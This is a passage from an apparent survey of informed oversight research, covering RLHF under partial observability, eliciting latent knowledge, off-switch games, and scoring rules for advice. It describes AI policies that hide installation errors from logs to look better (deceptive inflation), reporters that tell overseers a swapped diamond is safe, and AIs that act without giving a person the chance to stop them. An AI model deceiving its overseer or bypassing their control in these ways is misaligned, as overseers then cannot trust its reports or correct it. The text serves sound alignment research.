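For example, an AI solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the overseer's solutions don't match the AI's fragment, so the overseer cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any complete solution. In another example, the AI has to produce an output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, for some input that begins with 111. The AI can pick such an input and compute the output, but an overseer who sees only the output cannot check that such an input exists.

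In a comment on the entry, Christiano points out that these cases are easy to fix, because the overseer can reward the AI for showing the whole grid or the input. The problem is harder when a short proof can show that an answer is bad but not that it is good. Suppose the task is to produce a string that is *not* an output of the function for any short input beginning with 111. An honest AI picks a string at random and has no short proof that it follows the rule. An AI that broke the rule could prove it by revealing the input that produces its string, but it has no reason to do so.

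Christiano expects realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an action from an AI that is optimising for a high score. The overseer could reward an AI for useful information, but if that AI also chooses the action, it will favour actions that give it a lot to report. For example, a truck AI rewarded for each warning could raise its score by looking for bad bridges.

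Arbital also discusses showing the overseer the AI's thinking along with its action. That would give the overseer the missing information only if the overseer understood how this particular AI thinks.

### Searching among many actions

An overseer whose errors average out to zero can still overrate the actions the AI takes, because the AI searches for high scores. Suppose the true values of the available actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer's errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The top-rated of 1,000 actions then has an average rating of about 4.6, and the top-rated of a million has an average of about 6.9. In both cases, half of that average is error.

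In this example, the true value of the chosen action still rises from about 2.3 to about 3.4, so the wider search is worthwhile. The result depends on the shape of the curves. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, a wide enough search will mostly find errors.

An ideal overseer would correct for this by halving every rating, and the winning action would then be worth as much as its rating indicated. But to know how much to discount, the overseer would have to know how large the errors are, including on strange actions that only a powerful search finds.

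### Epistemic domination

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to know everything that an AI knows. No overseer could meet the obvious standard of having a more accurate estimate than the AI on every question, because even learning a true fact will almost certainly make some estimates less accurate.

Christiano's definition instead depends on whom an observer would trust. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the AI's. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the AI, from the observer's point of view, if

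E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about what the overseer and the AI believe, the observer's best guess is still what the overseer would say.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and the AI, after reading the gauge, puts it at 30%. An observer who heard both estimates would side with the AI, so this overseer does not dominate the AI. The observer would side with the overseer if, for example, the overseer had also seen the reading and knew that the gauge was broken.

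Domination would solve the problem of the hybrid expectation. Let X be the value of action a₁ minus the value of action a₂, and let Φ be the fact that the overseer scores a₁ higher. By the definition, the observer expects the difference in value to equal the difference in scores, which is positive. So if training makes the AI choose whatever scores highest, the observer should expect it to choose the better action. The same reasoning applies to search, because Φ can be the fact that a₁ has the highest score of a million actions. An overseer whose top ratings were half error would not satisfy the definition.

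### What domination would require

Applying the definition requires a way to determine what the AI believes. Christiano determines the overseer's beliefs by asking questions and accepting the answers. An AI might not answer honestly, or might not answer questions at all, so he allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe to make its moves. Or, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, one could conclude that it knows the number is prime.

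The overseer has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable reading produces, so nobody has to decide which of them the AI holds. A reading counts as reasonable if it adds no difficult reasoning of its own. Christiano calls this the least formal part of the definition.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues in *Nuances with ascription universality* that the readings should also cover any systems that helped create the AI, such as its training process. Suppose a chess engine fills a table with good moves and a second program looks moves up in it. The engine had beliefs about why a move is good, but the second program has none, so an overseer who knew everything the second program "believes" could still miss the reason for a move. Hubinger does not think this gap in the definition is necessarily hard to fix.

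No fixed overseer can dominate every possible AI, so Christiano uses more powerful overseers for more powerful AIs. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the overseer matched to it dominates it. He wants each overseer to be only slightly more powerful than its computation, since otherwise oversight would take too many resources. One candidate is a debate between AI systems, with a person as judge, in which the debaters share the internal workings of the network under examination throughout its training. Another is a large team of people and AI helpers with tools for interpreting the network. Christiano did not think any of the practical versions would plausibly work without further ideas.

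How hard domination is depends on how the AI reasons. Christiano considers programs that a search has selected because they predicted past data well:

- A program might make short deductions from rules, such as the rule that Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies. An overseer with the same data can check that the rules explain it, come to trust them, and follow the deductions.
- A program might simulate a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains facts about them, but the overseer needs a way to translate from atoms to people.
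- A program might forecast the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers under certain constraints. The overseer can see that its forecasts are good. To learn what else it knows, the overseer has to discover what the other numbers in the table stand for.

Christiano hopes that finding such a translation is not much harder than finding the program. He admits that this part is very speculative. He worries more about programs that work but are opaque than about an AI that designs another AI, because an overseer who understands the designer's reasons will also understand why the new system should work.

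Even full success would give a limited guarantee. Domination holds from some observer's point of view, and an overseer can satisfy only an observer whose knowledge it shares. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Domination also doesn't rule out failure. If an AI proposed a computer with a hidden back door, an overseer who dominated it would know about the back door. But a harmful plan might still succeed by luck if it relied on an assumption that the overseer had good reason to reject. Christiano accepts this risk because the observer would have no reason to expect a disaster.

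### Feedback from a partial view

The same hybrid appears when the overseer judges after the event but sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training language models on people's preferences. In its simplest form, a person looks at two pieces of AI behaviour and picks the better one. A program estimates each behaviour's value from many such choices, and training then steers the AI toward behaviour with a high estimated value.

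Let s be everything that happens in an episode and G(s) its true value to the person. The person sees only O(s), such as a log file, and forms beliefs B about what happened. The model assumes that the person compares episodes by their expected value under those beliefs, choosing the better-looking one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference in expected value and β measures how consistent the person is. The learning program, however, treats the person as having seen everything. With enough data, it will infer that episode s is worth

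G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the episodes s′ that might have happened. Constants that make no difference to training aside, this is how good the episode looks. The AI's policy then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the episodes it produces, although the person would want it to maximise J, the average of G. As in Christiano's hybrid, the AI's behaviour determines what the overseer sees, and the overseer's beliefs determine what that is worth.

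Lang and colleagues call the amount by which an episode looks better than it is its overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G). The amount by which it looks worse than it is is its underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). They use the averages of these errors over a policy's episodes to define two faults, both relative to some reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because it causes more overestimation.
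- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects an unfairly low impression at the cost of real value.

Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. The paper illustrates how giving information can be a fault with the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but make worse use of the time.

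Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the policy RLHF selects is not among the truly best, and a truly best policy is not among the best-looking ones, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to that truly best policy.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, its underestimation lower, or both. Given its higher J_obs and lower J, higher overestimation meets one of the two definitions, and lower underestimation meets the other.

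The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it does not indicate how large the errors will be or how often real training produces them. But it shows that a policy can go wrong in this setting only by exploiting what the overseer fails to see or by accepting a worse outcome in order to reveal it.

### Hiding an installation error

In one example, an AI installs graphics drivers on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also add code to the installation command to keep error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, hiding the failure subtracts one more point.

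If a log doesn't mention CUDA, the AI may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suspicion is the probability the overseer gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The table shows the average value of each policy in two versions of the example.

| What the AI does after installing the drivers | Truth, with 50% success | Appearance, with 50% suspicion | Truth, with 10% success | Appearance, with 90% suspicion |
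|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try openly, but hiding errors looks best to the overseer. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the overseer's average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 points. It would stop looking best only if the overseer's suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

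When the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the AI should stop after the drivers. But a highly suspicious overseer thinks the short log probably hides a failure, so the AI learns to attempt an installation that will usually fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it lowers the score by 3.5 points per episode. Changing the level of suspicion doesn't help, because whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, hiding errors sometimes produces a visible success and so looks better than stopping.

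Lang and colleagues tested the first of these patterns by training an AI with simulated overseers. The AI switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the formula predicted.

An overseer who knew the policy could avoid both mistakes. If the AI always hides errors, every short log means a hidden failure, and the AI's average rating falls from 4.5 to the correct 3.0. If the AI always stops, a short log means no failure was hidden. Lang and colleagues prove in general that J_obs equals J when the overseer knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic. Real overseers could at least become more suspicious as they catch an AI hiding things, but the model leaves this out because it keeps the overseer's beliefs fixed.

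In some cases, no rule for rating what the overseer sees will teach the AI the best action. Suppose the AI can take action A, B or C, and C is best. B's result looks the same to the overseer as C's usual result, and A's result looks different. B always produces its own result, but C occasionally produces A's instead. If the overseer prefers the look that B and C share, the AI learns B, which produces that look more reliably. If the overseer prefers the look of A's result, the AI learns A, even if A is no better than B.

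### Correcting for what the overseer believes

If the trouble comes from assuming the overseer saw everything, developers could try to model what the overseer believed. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball, and people rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball. A learning program with an accurate model of what those people believed could infer that they value holding the ball, and could reward that instead of hovering.

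Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases of software installation where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. Even with the overseer's beliefs given exactly, the AI learned the best policy in only three, and the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The failure came in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the overseer's beliefs. If the overseer considers them equally likely and both are worth 10, the feedback is equally consistent with a value of 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. A program that infers the second pair of values will train the AI to suppress errors. More data of the same kind would not show which pair is correct. Where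 the feedback does determine the values, small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the values.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think about an AI's behaviour in terms of features, such as whether code is simple or has a security flaw. It would be unrealistic to suppose instead that they hold probabilities over everything the AI might have done. Each feature f has a value R_f to the person. The true value of a behaviour s is Σ λ_f(s) · R_f, where λ_f(s) is how strongly the feature is present. The person's rating of an observation o is Σ ε_f(o) · R_f, where ε_f(o) is how strongly the person *believes* it is present.

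To recover the values from the ratings, a developer has to know the list of features, how strongly each is present in every behaviour, and how strongly the person believes each is present in every observation. The values R_f are then the only unknowns, and the ratings give one equation for each observation. It also helps to know something about the values in advance, for example that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

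Lang and Forré give an example in which a person rates code samples. The numbers in the table are the person's beliefs about each sample. Sample 4 has a security flaw that the person misses.

| Sample | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

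The person never believes that a security flaw is present in the first four samples, so the ratings of those samples alone contain no information about security flaws. A set of values that rewards flaws and one that punishes them fit these ratings equally well.

Adding sample 5, where the person notices the flaw, lets the program learn the right values even though the person still misses the flaw in sample 4. If the person rates sample 4 at +2 and sample 5 at −8, validity must be worth 2 and a security flaw −10. Sample 4 really has a flaw, so its true value is −8, although the person rated it +2.

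More generally, the ratings determine the value of every behaviour if each behaviour's true mixture of features is a weighted sum of mixtures that the person has believed to be present. This condition is much less demanding than requiring the person never to make mistakes, but they still have to recognise, at least some of the time, each kind of harm that the AI might cause.

The correction also depends on someone knowing about a flaw in sample 4 that the overseer is unaware of. Lang and Forré suggest getting the true features from the internal workings of a very capable AI model, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows). The developer would not need to know the person's exact concepts, as long as one linear translation from the model's internal features to the person's worked for both the truth and the person's beliefs, and the ratings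 left no ambiguity in terms of the model's features.

To estimate the person's beliefs, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate a person's answers while still internally representing what the person would miss, and in that case the correction could do harm. Suppose the first four samples have shown that validity is worth 2, and the model wrongly represents the person as having noticed the flaw in sample 4. The person's rating of +2 would then imply that security flaws don't reduce a sample's value.

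## Proposals to score by what the AI knows

Lang and Forré hope to read the true features of each behaviour from inside a capable model. If developers could do this reliably, they would hardly need to correct the overseer's ratings, because the AI could supply the facts and the overseer the values. This is the most direct form of AI-belief scoring. Less direct versions have the AI apply the overseer's values itself, or reward it for good advice.

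### A reporter for the diamond vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. But to predict that video, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering.

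The proposal is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. They would hope it also answers honestly in hard cases. The overseer could then score plans by its answers.

At least two reporters would get a perfect score in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them. In the easy cases people conclude the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. When the diamond has been swapped for a fake that no person could detect, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Scoring plans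 by the simulator's answers therefore amounts to scoring them by the overseer's beliefs. If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the AI turns out to think, so they look for any conceivable situation in which a method would fail, and drop the method if they find one. They don't claim that these situations are likely.

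An obvious way to improve the training data is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would match every label and still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans.

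AI assistants could teach people that physics, but there may not be enough computing power to teach them everything the predictor knows. The predictor learned by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment that trains neural networks, and people who learn by experiment and argument might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then people could not use it to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and most of the rest of their report is about how to solve it.

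Developers could also penalise features of the simulator other than its answers. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. If the predictor is large enough, though, the dictionary becomes more complex than the model of human reasoning.

A subtler proposal penalizes reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator has to wait to learn whether the screen will rip. However, a reporter can answer even sooner by saying "safe" once it has established either that the diamond is safe or that nobody will ever notice the theft. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize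 results* describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would believe.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about limiting how much computation the reporter uses. The predictor has already done the hard inference, which a translator can reuse but a simulator has to redo in human terms. They could not rule out that some set of sufficiently hard training questions would make answering honestly take less computation than simulating a human.

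### How much the impossibility theorem rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about the problem of the two reporters. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, all of the referee's decisions will be honest, but a few will be untruthful. Developers cannot see an AI's best guesses, so they have to reward answers they judge to be true.

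Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions gives the answers the evaluator would give. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the AI cannot anticipate them. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or one that imitates the evaluator, and nothing in the feedback favours either. For example, an AI trained on an engineer's flawless labels for ordinary code might learn to recognise bugs or to predict the engineer's labels. The two AIs would differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

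The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training methods that don't favor any AI over another that does equally well in training. Real training methods do favor some, such as those with simpler policies, and developers can also use what they find inside a model. So the theorem shows that feedback about answers alone can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often such training would work. It also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the ontology mismatch.

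### Experiments with known answers

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to steer that leaning in the right direction. During training they told a language model how good its evaluator was, and afterwards they told it that the evaluator was excellent. In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for agreeing with one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt indicated how suggestible the evaluator was.

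The researchers then set the label to 0%, which never appeared in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with scrambled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

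This is encouraging, but the setup is very different from the vault. The model could presumably already add. And whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than agreeing with it, so the labelled training included plenty of cases that rewarded honesty. An overseer who cannot recognise a fake diamond cannot provide such cases, and may not know how unreliable to say the evaluator is.

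In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels that named the slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated grader found 64.8% of the responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The same model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels only partly prevented the loss of even-handedness.

Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), they trained models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. When they translated one model's intermediate calculations into probabilities for the next word, its secret word, "smile", stood out in layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also covers methods that don't need access to the model's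 internals, such as getting a model to write the *user's* side of a conversation, where it may be more likely to reveal the secret. In both cases the researchers had planted the secret, so they could check whether a method had found it, but nobody could check a report about an undetectable theft that way.

### An AI that shares the overseer's goals

Developers would not need to ask the AI anything if it applied the overseer's values to its own beliefs. This is the idea behind an assistance game, in which a person and an AI receive the same payoff. The person's preferences determine that payoff, and the AI is initially unsure what those preferences are.

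Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to study whether an AI would let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, the AI can act, shut itself down, or wait for the person to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as shutting down. If the AI waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, so the average value is 5. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable the switch.

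That reasoning assumes the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

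| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person must decide from the version number alone. The person's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The AI can raise the average to 1.75 by running the older kind of code immediately and waiting only when it has the newer kind. So an AI with exactly the person's goals sometimes gives the person no chance to stop it, even when the person is perfectly rational.

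One might expect the AI to defer more as the person learns more, but the opposite can happen. In a variant, the system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best if the AI waits with both types of code, for an average of 1. When the person sees the whole number, the pair does best if the AI runs type A at once and waits only with type B, for an average of 4/3. If the AI still waited with both, the average would be 7/6. The gain comes from version 1.0, where a person who cannot tell the types apart has to refuse type A to avoid losing 5 on type B.

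Garber and colleagues show that the AI may also defer less when it knows less, or when it gains a limited way to send messages. But the AI can always wait without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows, which is the aim of informed oversight, or if the AI can pass on everything it has seen. In the file example, a full report would raise the average to 2, because the person would run the code only when it matched the system.

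Garber and colleagues argue that these cases can be a problem even though the AI is maximising the person's own payoff. In their view, the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the person cares about, which would give reasons to want the AI to wait even when waiting scores lower. Their examples prove that these reversals are possible in a single round of optimal play, but how often they would come up in practice is an open question.

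### An evaluator with a reason to mislead the AI

*Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, a post on an online forum for alignment research, describes an AI that treats each reward as evidence of what the overseer values and of what the overseer believed when giving it. The AI then maximises the value of the true state of the world, judged by its own beliefs, rather than the rewards themselves. The post conjectures that such an AI would not try to deceive the overseer. It would even have some reason to keep the overseer informed, because rewards from someone who knows what is going on are better evidence of that person's values.

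In an example from the discussion under the post, the AI can try to reach a state worth 10 points per step, though it may fail. It can also take a deluding action first, after which it ends up in a lookalike state worth −1. The evaluator thinks the deluding action probably does nothing, so when it sees what looks like the good state, it assigns a probability of 4/5 that the state is the good one. The rewards it gives then average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 per step. An AI that maximised reward would delude the evaluator, but the proposed AI makes the honest attempt because it knows that the lookalike state is worth −1.

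But one commenter noticed that the *evaluator* now has a reason to deceive. The AI does what is best by its own beliefs, so an evaluator with different beliefs will sometimes think the AI is making a mistake. The evaluator can then get results it considers better by giving rewards that misrepresent its values or beliefs.

In the truck and bridge example, the AI puts the chance of collapse at 30%, and the overseer, who distrusts the strain gauge, puts it at 1%. With the true values, the AI scores crossing at −143 and takes the detour, which the overseer considers a waste. If the overseer pretends that the penalty for a collapse is 20 points instead of 500, the AI scores crossing at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, and crosses. By lying about the stakes, the overseer has stopped the AI from acting on what it knows. If the gauge was right, the result is as bad as under overseer-belief scoring, and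 the AI has also learned that a bridge collapse matters little.

The post's author accepted the point and doubted that, in general, there is a pair of policies, one for the AI and one for the evaluator, that are each best given true beliefs about the other. The author did not think this was a big problem, because people would be wise to report their values honestly and not assume they know something the AI doesn't. That is good advice when the AI is in fact better informed, but an overseer with real doubts about the AI's beliefs will find it harder to follow.

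### Paying for advice

Economists and computer scientists have long studied a similar problem with human experts, who know more than the person asking and may care only about their fee. If the expert only has to make a forecast, a *proper scoring rule* solves the problem by setting the fee so that the expert earns the most on average by giving honest probabilities. The Brier rule, for example, pays the expert twice the probability they gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all their probabilities. If rain really has a 60% chance, an expert who forecasts 60% earns 0.52 on average, and one who forecasts 80% earns 0.44.

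The rule fails when someone acts on the forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that people can then check only the forecast for the action they chose. Othman and Sandholm, who introduced the problem, considered a broadcaster that wants to know how well each of two shows would do but has a free slot for only one.

Suppose show X has a 60% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 6, while show Y is certain to earn 4. The broadcaster airs whichever show has the higher forecast earnings and pays the expert by the Brier rule for that show's forecast. An honest expert gets X on the air and collects 0.52 on average. An expert who says that X has only a 30% chance gets Y on the air and collects 1 for a perfect forecast of Y, and because X never airs, nobody finds out that its forecast was false.

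The broadcaster can restore honesty by choosing the show at random, giving every show at least a small chance of airing. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that strict honesty about every action requires this. If a show has a one in a hundred chance of airing, the broadcaster multiplies the payment for its forecast by 100 when it does air. The average payment for a forecast then doesn't depend on how likely the show is to air, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. However, the decision maker must sometimes take an action that everyone expects to be bad. That may be tolerable for a television schedule, but it would also mean sometimes sending a truck across a bridge while the bridge's alarm is showing.

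Asking one expert for a single recommendation avoids the need for random choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments then make honest advice the best policy. For projects with positive expected earnings, a simple one is

payment = m · y − m²/2,

where m is what the expert forecasts that the recommended show will earn on average and y is what it does earn. The table compares it with the Brier rule.

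| What the expert recommends and forecasts | Broadcaster's average earnings | Average payment, Brier rule | Average payment, m · y − m²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with an honest 60% (m = 6) | 6 | 0.52 | 18 |
| X, exaggerated to 80% (m = 8) | 6 | 0.44 | 16 |
| Y, with an honest forecast (m = 4) | 4 | 1.00 | 8 |

The Brier rule punishes exaggeration but rewards recommending the worse show, because that show is easier to predict. The other payment discourages both. It amounts to selling the expert shares in the show at a rising price. Each share pays y, and the expert keeps buying until the price of the next share equals the y they expect, which reveals their expectation.

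Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment scheme that never rewards bad advice gives or sells the expert a stake in the project. They also prove that such schemes can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Any extra reward for accuracy about the risks, or about the chance of a particular outcome, would tempt the expert to recommend predictable actions. With several experts, the decision maker must also keep any of them from betting against the project, since that expert could profit by making it fail.

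Using this to train an AI leads back to outcome scoring. A stake in the project is a reward that rises with the observed result, so an adviser that can falsify the record has the same reason to do so as the truck AI with its camera. Advice can also change events without making any record false. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which change what consumers do and so change inflation. Proper scoring rules give higher scores, on average, when outcomes are nearly certain, so a forecaster that can influence outcomes gains by making them more predictable, whether or not that makes them better.

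Friedl and colleagues add that a payment scheme assumes that the expert wants money and depends on continued payment. A deployed AI usually gets no reward for its answers, so its training has to leave it with a lasting tendency to be honest. A well-designed payment does not by itself guarantee that tendency.

### When to let the AI decide

An overseer who cannot extract the AI's knowledge may still be wise to let it decide. Past results only partly show whether the AI knows more than the overseer. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an observer who wants to know whether a decision maker or an adviser is better informed. The observer sees how the adviser's recommendation turned out only when the decision maker made the same choice.

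Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when handing over a decision is rational for someone who is unsure of both the AI's beliefs and its values. They begin with an AI that has the overseer's values. In the notation used earlier, where p stands for the overseer's probabilities and q for the AI's, the overseer *totally trusts* the AI if

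E_p[X | E_q(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. That is, on learning that the AI expects at least t, the overseer also expects at least t. An overseer who suspects that the AI is too optimistic about bridges fails this test: told that the AI expects at least 9 points from crossing, such an overseer might expect only 2. Dorst and colleagues had proved in 2021 that an overseer should be willing to hand over *every* possible decision exactly when total trust holds. It is roughly the reverse of Christiano's epistemic domination, in which an observer sides with the overseer against the AI.

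The condition is even harder to meet if the AI's values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, an overseer should hand over every decision only if learning exactly what the AI believes and wants would lead the overseer to rank all the available acts the same way the AI does. They think this is rarely true in practice, which is a reason for caution about full automation even with very capable systems.

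It takes much less to justify handing over one kind of decision. Suppose an overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The AI always knows whether it will rain but is badly underconfident, so it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. If the bet costs between $0.40 and $0.60, the AI accepts only when the bet will win. At any other price, it does what the overseer would have done. The overseer should therefore let the AI choose at every price. They could still disagree about some bets, because an overseer who heard the AI say 60% would know that rain was certain and want to accept at $0.90, while the AI would refuse.

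Misaligned values can cancel the benefit of better information. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gains 2 on average by always opening it. Bob, before deciding, learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If he had Alice's values, she would gain about 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal chance, so he sometimes opens it when, for Alice's sake, he should leave it shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when he should open it. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices gain Alice about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets without him.

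The framework also accounts for *reach*, the options that the AI has and the overseer lacks. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach only three boxes and averages about 0.67 points if she chooses well. Bob can reach the same three and two better ones, and averages 1.9. Alice could give him more than a point per box and still end up with more than she would get alone. Reach can also make things worse, because an AI's extra options may include sophisticated manipulation, or negotiations with stakes that no person would have taken on.

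To use any of this, the overseer needs estimates of the AI's accuracy, values and reach, and those estimates are again the overseer's own beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the overseer improve them by handing over some decisions, keeping others, and comparing the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method of this kind settled on the right policy. They consider the approach suitable for frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, and less suitable as the stakes rise.

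## Experiments on grading steps or final answers

Most experiments that compare feedback on steps with feedback on results use mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and a person can follow the reasoning. These experiments test process supervision in OpenAI's sense, which is the grading of written steps. A ban on rewarding real-world consequences would rule out almost nothing in a maths problem, because solving one has so few.

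### Grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison, on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. For example, one model correctly answered that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but only after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

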